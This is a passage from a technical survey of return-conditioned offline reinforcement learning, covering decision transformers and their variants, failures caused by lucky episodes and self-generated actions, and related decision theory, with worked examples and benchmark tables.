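Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of 20 points joined by one-way links. An agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal point, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps left. The training data are 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, none of them an attempt to reach the goal.

In this experiment, the transformer also predicts the return-to-go, so nobody has to know the length of the shortest path in advance. The program multiplies the predicted probability of each path length k by (11 − k)¹⁰ and renormalises. This raises the odds of a two-step path relative to a four-step path by a factor of about 12. The model picks a short but plausible length, predicts an action to match, and repeats this at the next point.

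The resulting paths were nearly as short as the best possible ones. Many reproduced a direct stretch from one of the random walks, but 15.8% did not appear in any single walk, and the model had assembled them from pieces of several. Chen and colleagues used this reweighting only in the illustration. In their main experiments, the user chose the return.

#### Results in 2021

For the Atari games, the training data were 500,000 steps, 1% of the experience a DQN agent had gathered while learning. The main comparison was with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns action values but keeps them low for actions that the data don't support. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions without using returns. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is a professional human player.

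| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning | Cloning the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Chen and colleagues describe the decision transformer as comparable to CQL in three of the four games, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Each decision transformer score is an average over three training runs, and the Breakout score has a spread of 97.5. Neither method exceeded 3% of human performance in Seaquest.

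The continuous-control tests used D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots. Each of three robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker) has three datasets: one from a mediocre policy, one from the training history of such a policy, and one that adds expert episodes to mediocre ones. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 across the nine datasets, against 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning. Three other offline methods scored between 34 and 48. The decision transformer beat CQL on five of the nine datasets, and much of its lead came from the Hopper and Walker training histories.

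The decision transformer's advantage over CQL was larger when reward came late. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room and open a door in the third, and it was rewarded only for opening the door. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. On the three Hopper datasets, CQL's scores ranged from 48 to 111 but fell below 10 when all reward was moved to the final step, while the decision transformer's scores hardly changed.

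Return-to-go labels attach the final result directly to every earlier action, whereas value-based methods have to carry information about a late reward backwards step by step, using their own estimates as training targets. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the decision transformer works without CQL's built-in pessimism because it doesn't maximise any learned function. A method that searches for the action with the highest learned value tends to find actions whose values it has overestimated.

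### What the variants change

The Trajectory Transformer, which Michael Janner, Qiyang Li and Sergey Levine published at almost the same time, restores the search. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as modeling states, actions and rewards together and searching for high-return trajectories with a method similar to beam search, which extends several partial sequences at once and keeps only the few most promising. The user doesn't have to request a return, because the program compares predicted futures and acts on the best it finds. This is much closer to planning in the everyday sense, and it again depends on the predictions being accurate for the trajectories it searches.

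The multi-game decision transformer of Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, changes who chooses the return. A suitable request differs from game to game and from moment to moment, which makes choosing by hand impractical for a model that plays 41 Atari games. Lee and colleagues moved the return after the observation in the sequence, so that the model predicts how much reward is likely to follow from the current screen. The program tilts that prediction upwards before drawing a return from it:

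P(R | expert) ∝ P(R) × exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest possible returns, and κ, which Lee and colleagues set to 10, controls the strength of the tilt. If the bounds are the ends of the model's return scale, −20 and 100, the tilt raises the probability of a return of 40 relative to that of a return of 10 by a factor of about 12. A return to which the model assigns very low probability stays improbable unless the tilt is large enough to compensate. The model then predicts an action for the sampled return, and the procedure repeats at the next step.

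This is the exponential tilting used in control as inference, with a temperature of 12 points of return. Drawing a return from the tilted distribution, then an action given that return, produces the same action probabilities as conditioning on the optimality variable. The procedure therefore shares that method's tendency to favor risky actions that get a high return only by luck.

Lee and colleagues trained the model on 4.1 billion steps from DQN agents at every stage of learning. Their largest version, with 200 million parameters, reached 126% of human-level performance across the 41 games, compared with 101% for the play in the training data. Both figures average over the middle half of the games, which limits the effect of extreme scores. The model beat behaviour cloning in 31 games. Its performance rose steadily with model size, whereas CQL's did not improve. Agents trained on a single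 game were still better. Lee and colleagues did only one training run because of the computation required, and they selected games in which DQN does much better than random play.

RvS, which Emmons and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the transformer with a small feedforward network that takes the state and the desired return as input. This is much like upside-down reinforcement learning, but RvS trains on a fixed dataset. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that RvS matches the decision transformer on most D4RL locomotion datasets with a small fraction of the parameters, and concludes that conditioning accounts for most of the performance on those datasets.

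That conclusion may not extend to Atari. When Chen and colleagues gave the decision transformer only the current step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. They suggest that a longer history helps the model identify which of the many policies in the data it is continuing.

Diffusion versions generate all the steps of a trajectory together, starting from random noise and refining it over many passes, with the desired return as an input to each pass. They can represent several ways of reaching the same return, such as the two routes around an obstacle, without averaging them.

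In *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025) train a generator network that takes a desired return and outputs the weights of a second network, which then acts as an ordinary policy for the whole episode. Following the upside-down method, the program generates a policy, adds noise to its weights, measures its return and stores the policy with that return. The generator then learns to reproduce the stored weights when given that return as a command.

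An earlier method, GoGePo, also generated policies on request but needed a second network to evaluate them. Over 20 runs per task, the simpler generator matched GoGePo on Hopper, with a mean return of 2,070, and fell slightly short on Swimmer, with 300 against 320. It took longer than GoGePo to reach the maximum of 1,000 on a pendulum task, and its final returns varied more between runs on some tasks. Averaging is a risk here too, since the average of two good sets of weights may be a bad policy. Di Ventura and colleagues rarely saw this happen, possibly because the generator's starting point biases it towards one arrangement of weights.

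### How the methods compare now

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the decision transformer where it had looked strongest, on tasks with delayed reward. Their main competitor was filtered behaviour cloning, which keeps the top 10% of episodes (or only the successful ones, if the outcome is yes or no) and trains a small feedforward network to imitate them. These are the average scores over the nine D4RL datasets, with all reward moved to the last step:

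| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 78.2 |
| Decision transformer | 75.4 |
| Decision transformer, trained on the filtered data | 72.9 |
| CQL | 40.8 |
| Behaviour cloning on all data | 38.7 |

Filtered cloning scored higher than the decision transformer on seven of the nine datasets. On two robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 86% for the decision transformer. Filtered cloning also trained about three times as fast, with half the parameters. The differences in score are smaller than the typical spread between training runs, so they are stronger evidence that filtering is as good as conditioning on these tasks than that it is better.

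We would expect a tie if filtering and conditioning are the same idea, as Russo argues. When the outcome is only success or failure, both networks estimate π₊, and conditioning can help only by learning more about the environment from failed episodes.

Conditioning on return may have an advantage over cloning the best data when data are scarce or varied. In the Atari tests of 2021, the best 10% of the data came to about 50,000 steps, and cloning them gave far worse scores than the decision transformer. On D4RL, where data are plentiful, Chen and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally, averaging 56.1 for the decision transformer and 56.7 for cloning across the eight datasets they compared. Lee and colleagues found that their model did better when trained on all the data than when trained on the best 10%, and better than cloning that 10%.

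When rewards arrive throughout the episode, how the decision transformer compares with value-based learning depends on the benchmark. Omori and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bhargava and colleagues in which CQL beat the decision transformer on the original D4RL datasets but lost to it on the robot-arm tasks. The D4RL result reverses the 2021 ranking by Chen and colleagues, who took their CQL scores from the original CQL paper instead of running the method. That may explain some of the difference. From this and other earlier work, Omori and colleagues conclude that the decision transformer is rarely the best choice for robot tasks in which the agent gets the state directly as numbers. They did not run tests with frequent rewards themselves, and their conclusion does not cover tasks with visual input.

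Much of the later work combines the two approaches. The Q-learning decision transformer, for example, replaces the recorded returns in the training labels with learned values. Suppose one episode reaches a promising state but earns only 10 because of a later mistake, while other episodes earn 90 from the same state. The recorded return labels the first episode's good opening with 10, so a request for 90 would not produce that opening. A learned value can bring the label closer to 90. Omori and colleagues report that another hybrid, the Q-value regularized decision transformer of 2024, consistently outperformed both standard decision transformers and classical value-based methods on D4RL.

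*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses action values to guide return-conditioned training, and *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) feeds the return into the network separately from the token sequence.

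## What goes wrong when past success was luck?

Conditioning on a high return selects episodes in which the agent acted well, along with episodes in which it acted badly and got lucky. Repeating the actions from a lucky episode doesn't reproduce the luck, so a network that has learned from such episodes may take a bad gamble and earn far less than the user requested. Collecting more data doesn't fix this. Effective remedies change what the network conditions on, and nearly all of them require estimating average returns, a step that return conditioning had dropped.

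### A losing gamble among the successes

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a one-step gambling environment. The agent has three actions, which the data policy takes equally often. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The small gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The large gamble averages −5 and never gives exactly 1.

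Suppose the dataset has 600 episodes and a user requests a return of 1:

| Action | Episodes | Episodes that returned 1 | Probability given a return of 1 | True average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 200 | 200 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Small gamble | 200 | 100 | 0.33 | −2.5 |
| Large gamble | 200 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The 300 selected episodes all returned 1, but an agent that copies their actions earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17 on average. The small gamble looks as good as the safe action because conditioning removed the 100 episodes in which the gamble lost. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could produce this set of episodes in the real environment. Exact inference with an optimality variable is optimistic in the same way, since it also raises the assumed odds of winning.

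Conditioning still improves on the data policy, which has an average return of −2.17, and raises the chance of a return of 1 from 50% to 83%. But the safe action would have achieved that return every time.

A larger dataset would only make the estimate of 0.33 more precise. Paster and colleagues checked this on a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. Increasing the training data from 5% of the dataset to all 5 million frames made no difference to the return-conditioned agent's performance.

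They also tested Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that it sometimes fails to block in the rightmost column. Half the training games come from a near-perfect player and half from one that only stacks pieces in that column, hoping for a lapse. A win in the data may therefore reflect good play or an opponent's mistake. These are the best average scores each method reached, where 1 is the maximum and ESPER is the remedy that Paster and colleagues propose:

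| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The decision transformer's Connect Four score is doubtful. The paper's text lists the transformer's best average return as 0.2, and a return-conditioned feedforward network scored 0.24. The other results fit the theory, although each is an average over only three training runs.

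Standard benchmarks had hidden the problem because the D4RL robot tasks and the Atari games are deterministic or nearly so, and an agent can often succeed in them by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before.

### When return conditioning works

Paster and colleagues prove that a success-conditioned policy can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing that outcome doesn't change the probability of any chance event, given the episode so far. A return of 1 doesn't meet this condition in the gambling environment, because knowing the return raises the probability that the small gamble paid off from 50% to 100%.

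Few environments are perfectly deterministic, so it matters how much damage a little randomness does. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive a limit on the damage under three conditions:

- **Near-determinism:** at each step, the reward and next state depart from a fixed rule with probability at most ε.
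- **Return coverage:** from every starting state, the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least α.
- **Consistency:** after each step, the request falls by exactly the reward received, as a decision transformer's return-to-go does.

If episodes last H steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and data are unlimited, then:

requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

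Counting accidents, meaning steps that depart from the fixed rule, shows roughly where the main term comes from. An episode contains an accident with probability at most about Hε. Even if every accident led to the requested return, episodes with accidents would make up at most Hε/α of the selected ones. Mistaking an accident for skill lowers the return by at most H, the largest possible return, so the main term is H²ε/α.

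Suppose an episode has 10 steps and ε is 0.001. If a tenth of the episodes in the data reached the requested return, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one in a hundred did, the limit rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the largest possible shortfall. Rare returns are risky to request because luck could explain every episode that reached them.

When ε is zero, the shortfall disappears, and a user who requests the best achievable return gets an optimal policy, provided that return occurs in the data. This holds even if the starting state is random.

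Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that conditioning on a return can perform very badly when ε is small but not zero. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and another gives 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Every episode that returned 1 used the second action, so requesting a return of 1 leads the predictor to choose that action, which yields 0.01 on average. The user can avoid this by requesting 0.99 instead.

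In another of their examples, no requested outcome reliably produces the good action. The data policy takes the good action in 1% of episodes and a bad action in the rest. The good action succeeds 99% of the time and the bad one 1% of the time. In 10,000 episodes, the good action averages 99 successes from 100 attempts, and the bad action averages 99 from 9,900. Conditioning on success therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds half the time, while always taking the good action would succeed 99% of the time.

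With limited data, the bound gains a second term that is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the dataset's size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The term caused by chance doesn't shrink with more data.

Limited data coverage can be a problem even without chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic environment in which conditioning on a return favours the better opening move only when that return is very high. Observing one such return takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes for a task of H steps, or ten billion for 20 steps. A method that learns values step by step needs only data that includes each individual transition.

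### Averaging over similar episodes

ESPER, short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations, replaces each episode's return with the average return of a cluster of similar episodes. It has three stages:

1. A clustering network gives each episode a label. Training rewards labels that help predict the agent's actions and penalises labels that help a second network predict the environment's next state.
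2. Another network estimates the average return of the episodes with each label.
3. A decision transformer trains on the same episodes, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling environment, the label can depend on which action the agent took but not on whether it won. The three clusters have average returns of 1, −2.5 and −5. Winning and losing small gambles are now both labeled −2.5, so requesting a return of 1 leads only to the safe action.

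ESPER also follows requests more closely. In the game 2048, users could set it to win anywhere from 30% to 80% of the time. When the environment is deterministic, each episode can have its own cluster, and the method reduces to ordinary return conditioning. On the nine D4RL robot datasets, Paster and colleagues report average scores of 64.2 for ESPER and 62.7 for the decision transformer.

The method needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, which may be hard to learn. Training two networks against each other is also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and different runs can produce different clusters.

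Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER removes information about random states but not about random rewards, and that it can blend two very different behaviours with the same average return. They also found a counterexample to the original proof, and Paster and colleagues corrected the theory. The guarantee now requires a policy that remembers the whole episode, although policies without memory worked well in their tests.

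### Removing what the agent cannot control

Yang and colleagues propose a method, also called Dichotomy of Control, that removes both kinds of information. It compresses the future of each episode into a code, z, and trains the policy to predict actions from z and the history, so z has to contain information about what the agent will do. A constraint keeps out information about luck by requiring z to have zero mutual information with each reward and next state, given the history and the current action. This means that once the history and action are known, also knowing z doesn't help predict the reward or next state. The constraint plays the same role for a policy learned from data as Levine's remedy of holding the environment's dynamics fixed during inference.

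Earlier methods limited the total information in the code without distinguishing actions from luck. A tight limit removes useful information about actions, and a loose one leaves in information about luck.

A user can't ask for a return directly, because the code z is not a return. Another network estimates the average return for each code, and the program samples many codes and picks the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy will earn that estimate on average if the data match the environment, training is perfect and the constraint holds exactly. In practice, a penalty during training enforces the constraint only approximately.

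Dichotomy of Control tested its method on the problem with a rarely used good action, varying how rare and how good that action was. With 1,000 samples, return conditioning and imitation of the successes both chose the two actions about equally often, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible score. If the better action succeeds 90% of the time, the first two methods average 0.5 and Dichotomy of Control averages about 0.9.

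In FrozenLake, a grid world where the agent sometimes slips sideways, the advantage of Dichotomy of Control over the decision transformer depended on how many of the recorded actions were random. At 30%, the two methods performed about equally. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control was ahead. At 70%, it still learned a reasonable policy, while the decision transformer was little better than plain imitation. Dichotomy of Control also generally beat the decision transformer on simulated robot tasks with added noise, especially the harder ones. Like the decision transformer, it struggles to combine the good parts of different episodes.

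### Conditioning on a learned value

The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the expected return from the state it was taken in. In *ACT*, Gao, Wu and colleagues first estimate these expected returns, then label every recorded action with its advantage and train a transformer to predict actions from the labels. To choose an action, the program gives the transformer a label equal to the highest advantage available in the current state, as estimated by another network.

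In the gambling environment, the state has a value of −2.17 under the data policy, so the advantage is 3.17 for the safe action, −0.33 for the small gamble and −2.83 for the large gamble. Each gamble gets the same label whether it won or lost, so luck no longer affects the choice.

On 2048, ACT reached a 100% success rate, higher than ESPER's. It also beat the decision transformer on robot tasks with random noise. Cloning the best 10% of episodes did poorly on those tasks, and its score fell sharply as training continued. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the high-return episodes.

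ACT's drawback appears when reward comes late. With all reward moved to the final step, it averaged 81.7 over four robot datasets, below the decision transformer's 88.0 but above the 62.7 and 13.4 of purely value-based methods. For these tasks, Gao and colleagues calculated advantages from each episode's actual return, because learned values can be unreliable when rewards are sparse. That version is nearly the same as conditioning on the return, so it loses the protection against luck. A user with late rewards and a random environment has to compromise between handling the late rewards and protecting against luck.

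*Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses learned values in both training and action selection. It keeps the requested return as an input but weights each training example by the exponential of three times the action's advantage. An action with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as one with an advantage of zero. This is exponential tilting again, applied to an average that already includes the bad outcomes. Another term in the training objective favours actions with high estimated values.

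To choose an action, the program tries several requested returns in parallel, predicts five steps ahead for each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total estimated value. Across the nine D4RL robot datasets, the method averaged 84.1, while the decision transformer averaged 76.2. Offline training took about five hours, compared with one hour for a purely value-based method.

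Zheng and colleagues say that their method does particularly well in stochastic settings, but their main tests use D4RL tasks and Atari games. Gains on these benchmarks suggest that learned values help in general, but don't show that they solve the luck problem. The same is true for other hybrids tested only on these benchmarks. Searching for the highest estimated value also brings back the risk of overestimation. Work on such hybrids continued in 2026 with *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*.

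### Ignoring the return where chance is high

Another approach still conditions on the return, but only where luck has little influence. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) introduces a version called UNREST for self-driving cars, where other road users are the main source of chance.

UNREST trains two networks to predict the distribution of future returns. One is given the episode up to the car's latest action, and the other is also given the state that followed. If their predictions differ greatly, the environment's response had a large effect on the return, and UNREST marks that step as uncertain.

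In stretches with little uncertainty, the policy conditions on the reward collected up to the next uncertain stretch and the number of steps until then. In uncertain stretches, a blank marker replaces the return and the policy imitates the expert driver. A small additional network estimates the uncertainty as the car drives.

Shortening the return helps because luck accumulates over time. It loses little in driving, since a good decision at one junction rarely depends on what happens several junctions later. That would not hold in a game where an early move determines the ending. Imitation also limits the policy to roughly the expert's level in the situations where chance matters most. Li and colleagues report driving scores on the CARLA simulator that are 5.2 points above strong alternatives in familiar scenarios and 6.5 points above in new ones.

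UNREST avoids building a full model of traffic, but it still has to predict returns. Some estimate of this kind seems unavoidable, because one winning episode can't show whether the small gamble was a good choice, and conditioning removes the losing episodes that would. A remedy has to recover the information in those episodes, usually by averaging over wins and losses, which is a value estimate. The hybrids still train the policy by supervised learning, but they lose much of the simplicity that made return conditioning attractive.

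### Text, tools and other people

A language model that only writes text mostly avoids the problem, because its environment only appends each token. The model chooses its tokens at random, but that randomness is part of the policy, so conditioning can control it. If a deterministic program checks the answer, an answer that succeeded once will succeed again. This is the deterministic case in which Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that return conditioning can be optimal.

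The score has to be deterministic too. Human raters might give the same answer different ratings on different days, so some high ratings would be luck. Lack of knowledge has a similar effect. A model may guess the right answer to a question it doesn't understand, and exact conditioning on that question would repeat the correct guess. But a network that has to answer new questions learns only that successful answers are sometimes guesses.

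The full problem of chance returns when something outside the model, such as a search tool, a user or an opponent, writes part of the text. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real tasks that involve chance, and they expect other agents to be the largest source of that chance.

Suppose a travel assistant can buy a ticket now for $200 or wait for a sale. If it waits, it pays $100 one time in ten and $300 otherwise, for an average of $280. Every record of a $100 trip shows the assistant waiting, so a model conditioned on that price will wait. Training only on the assistant's messages, not the airline's replies, doesn't fix this, because selecting the $100 trips has already removed the cases in which waiting failed.

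## What goes wrong when the model reads its own actions as evidence?

Once a predictor has chosen an action, that action becomes part of its input for the next prediction. In the training data, people's actions reflected their knowledge and skill. An action sampled from the predictor is not evidence of either, but the predictor processes it in the same way. The agent may therefore act as if it had seen something that only the people in the data saw. It may also avoid a good plan because those people usually failed to finish it. Even a perfect predictor has both problems, so a larger model or more data of the same kind won't remove them.

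### Acting on information nobody gave it

Douglas and colleagues describe an expert trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and who always profits by buying before every rise and selling before every fall. The records include the trades and profits but not the trader's private information. If rises and falls are equally common, a predictor trained on these records correctly predicts that the expert will buy or sell with probability 0.5 each, and will profit either way.

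If a program carries out the predicted trades, it is in effect tossing a coin, so half its trades lose money. But after each trade the predictor still forecasts a guaranteed profit, because every purchase in its data came just before a price rise. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion.

The error comes from conditioning on an action when the right operation is to intervene with it. Conditioning treats the action as a clue about everything connected with it, including its causes. Intervening, which the notation do(buy) marks, means that something unrelated to the hidden facts set the action, so only its effects matter. For the trader, the two calculations are:

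P(profit | buy) = P(rise | buy) × 1 + P(fall | buy) × 0 = 1

P(profit | do(buy)) = P(rise) × 1 + P(fall) × 0 = 0.5

The second line uses the original probability of a rise, because a coin toss carries no information about the market. It also uses the fact that buying before a fall loses money, which is missing from the records because the expert never did it. Ortega and colleagues stress that working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. If the records included the private information, both calculations would give the same answer.

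Delusions do more harm when the agent chooses repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues modelled a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best starts by giving each a 0.2 probability of being the best.

Suppose the imitator happens to pull arm 3 and wins nothing:

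| | Pull treated as a clue | Pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| P(arm 3 is best) before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the pull, before the result | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After winning nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In the first column, arm 3 looks better after a random choice and a loss than it did at the start. Ortega and colleagues ran the conditioning and intervening versions three times each, with 20 rounds per run. In one conditioning run, the model pulled a bad arm 19 times and won only five times. In another it mostly pulled a different bad arm, and in the third it found the best one. In all three intervening runs, the model switched between arms at first and then mostly pulled the best one. Six short runs are only an illustration, but their results match the arithmetic.

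Ortega and colleagues point out that requesting a goal can cause the same mistake before the agent has done anything. In the commuter example, the bridge was open on 40% of all days, but on 54.5% of the days when a given local arrived on time. A predictor conditioned on arriving on time therefore behaves as if the bridge were more likely to be open than it is, even though the newcomer's request doesn't affect the bridge.

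### Training on the model's own choices

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching, which needs an expert who is present during training and knows the hidden facts. At each step:

1. The model predicts the expert's next action.
2. A program samples an action from that prediction and carries it out.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and training raises the probability of that answer.
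4. The episode continues from the model's action, and the model learns to predict the observation that follows in the ordinary way.

The model's past actions now depend on the hidden facts only through earlier observations. Training therefore teaches it to infer those facts only from the results of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the record shows a purchase and the model samples a sale, the record doesn't show what would have happened after a sale. Switching to another record that begins with a sale doesn't help, because the hidden facts may have been different when it was made. The problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence. Ortega and colleagues left it open.

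Douglas and colleagues tested a less demanding remedy, in which the model tries the task and then trains on the results. In their game, a player flips one switch at a time until 15 switches match a secret code. Ten digits of the code never change, and the other five are random in each game. A small transformer trains on games played by experts who know the whole code. It can learn the ten fixed digits but has to guess the other five.

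Because experts never need a second try, the model predicts that the lock will open after it has flipped the unknown switches once. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, flipping each once tries only four of the eight combinations, yet the model was almost certain of success.

Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance. They then trained the model further on its own games, with failures labeled as such. They trained a third model only on random play.

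| Training data | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play | Not reported | 0.05% |

For comparison, a model that is certain of an event whose true probability is one in four has a divergence of 1.386 nats. The extra training removed most of the delusion but barely changed how often the model opened the lock. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a model without the delusion can choose better strategies, such as trying more combinations, but these figures offer little support for this. Flipping each of the five unknown switches once tries 6 of the 32 combinations, or 19%, which is close to both success rates. Doing much better would take a long search, which no expert game contains.

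The expert games were still valuable, since the model that learned from random play almost never opened the lock. Douglas and colleagues argue that training on expert games first and practicing afterward is efficient, because the model learns the structure of the task from plentiful records and then needs relatively little practice to lose the delusion. The practice requires only new codes and a way to see whether the lock opened, not an expert.

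### Judging a plan by how other people finished it

The other problem, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence, occurs when a predictor underrates an opening move that past agents followed up badly. It can happen even when the records are complete.

In their example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Starting with a heart wins half the time, and starting with a diamond but choosing a heart later always loses.

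Suppose the training data come from players who choose every card at random. Each of the eight sequences has probability 1/8, so:

P(diamond first and win) = 1/8

P(heart first and win) = 4/8 × 1/2 = 1/4

P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

Two thirds of the winners started with a heart, so the success-conditioned policy starts with a heart two thirds of the time. When it starts with a diamond, it always wins, because the only winners who started that way played two more diamonds and the policy does the same. The predictor assigns a diamond opening a 1/4 chance of winning, which is correct for random players but wrong for the agent that uses its predictions. That agent wins 2/3 of its games, compared with 3/8 for random players, but it could have won every game by always starting with a diamond.

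The agent becomes more cautious as the plan gets longer. This table extends the game so that the player needs more diamonds in a row:

| Diamonds needed | Chance that a random player wins after a diamond opening | P(diamond first, given a win) | Win rate of the success-conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.50 |

Each extra card gives a random player another chance to spoil the plan, so fewer of the winners started with it. More skilful players reduce the problem but don't remove it. If half the players open with a diamond and then play each later diamond with probability 0.9, conditioning on a win in the ten-card version still gives the best opening a probability of only 0.44.

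A few experts in the data don't help much either. If 1% of players always play diamonds and the rest play at random, a player who opens with a diamond has only a 2% chance of being an expert. Douglas and colleagues explain that the first move suggests the player is weak, so the model predicts failure.

A success-conditioned policy never fails when chance doesn't affect the outcome, so this caution lowers the win rate only because hearts can win by luck.

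Intervening on the first card doesn't solve the problem. Forcing a random player to open with a diamond still gives a 1/4 chance of winning, because the later cards are random. Always choosing the opening that wins more often in random play is worse than conditioning on a win, since the agent then always opens with a heart and wins half its games. The agent has to judge each opening by how it will play afterward. Training it on its own games helps, because diamond openings in those games always lead to a win. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this training leads to an optimal policy under certain conditions, and they tried it on tic-tac-toe.

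They also suggest leaving both flaws in place as a safety measure, by designing training data that make a capable model underestimate what it could do. This limit would be fragile, because the further training that turns predictive models into assistants often uses the model's own outputs.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Causal decision theory, the main rival of evidential decision theory, recommends the action with the best effects instead of the one that would be the best news. The usual example of the difference is the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is bad news because it suggests that the smoker has the lesion, but giving it up would not prevent cancer.

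Which decision theory a trained system follows may depend on its feedback. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent that learns to repeat what worked well comes to follow evidential decision theory. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) applies a similar idea to the smoking lesion problem. An agent that learns only from what happened would avoid smoking, while one that also learns what would have happened had it acted differently would smoke.

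The Alignment Forum post *language models can be utility maximising agents* makes the same distinction between two ways of building an agent from a transformer. It calls the agent evidential if the program tries every action, predicts the return for each and takes the best. It says that counterfactual teaching would make the agent causal. A commenter disagrees, arguing that delusions come from a change between training and use. The commenter's analogy is a person who avoids the doctor in order to be healthy, because healthy people rarely go.

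The comment's explanation fits the stock trader example better. Among traders with no private information, buying leads to a profit half the time, so an evidential agent that learned from those traders would make the right forecast. The delusion comes from using the wrong traders' records, which is a mistake under either theory.

The two theories still disagree when the link between an action and a hidden fact continues to hold once the model is in use. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but the copies always make the same choice, and both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. These agents reason evidentially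 and can cooperate with their copies. An agent's action in this case is good evidence about what its copy will do, so a rule that it should always ignore such evidence would be too strong. The argument is mathematical and concerns idealised agents.

Other training methods also have trouble when the environment responds to the agent's policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that agents trained to estimate action values may never settle on the best policy in such environments. Oesterheld (2019) shows that if an overseer, such as a human judge, scores each action by its expected value, the agent's behaviour depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's.

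When a plan has several steps, we must also choose what to treat as evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines two evidential theories. One treats the next action as evidence and the other the whole future policy. The causal theory doesn't split this way, because future interventions provide no extra evidence. A similar distinction matters in the card game, where the chance of winning is 25% given that a random player opened with a diamond, but 100% given that a player will choose diamonds throughout.

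### What happens in language models

Douglas and colleagues give an example of how a delusion could produce a false statement. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", and the guess becomes part of its input. Because people who confidently state a name in writing have usually checked it, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues expect the same problem whenever a model treats its own words as evidence of what a knowledgeable writer had in mind. A commenter on *language models can be utility maximising agents* doubts, without more evidence, that this explains hallucination.

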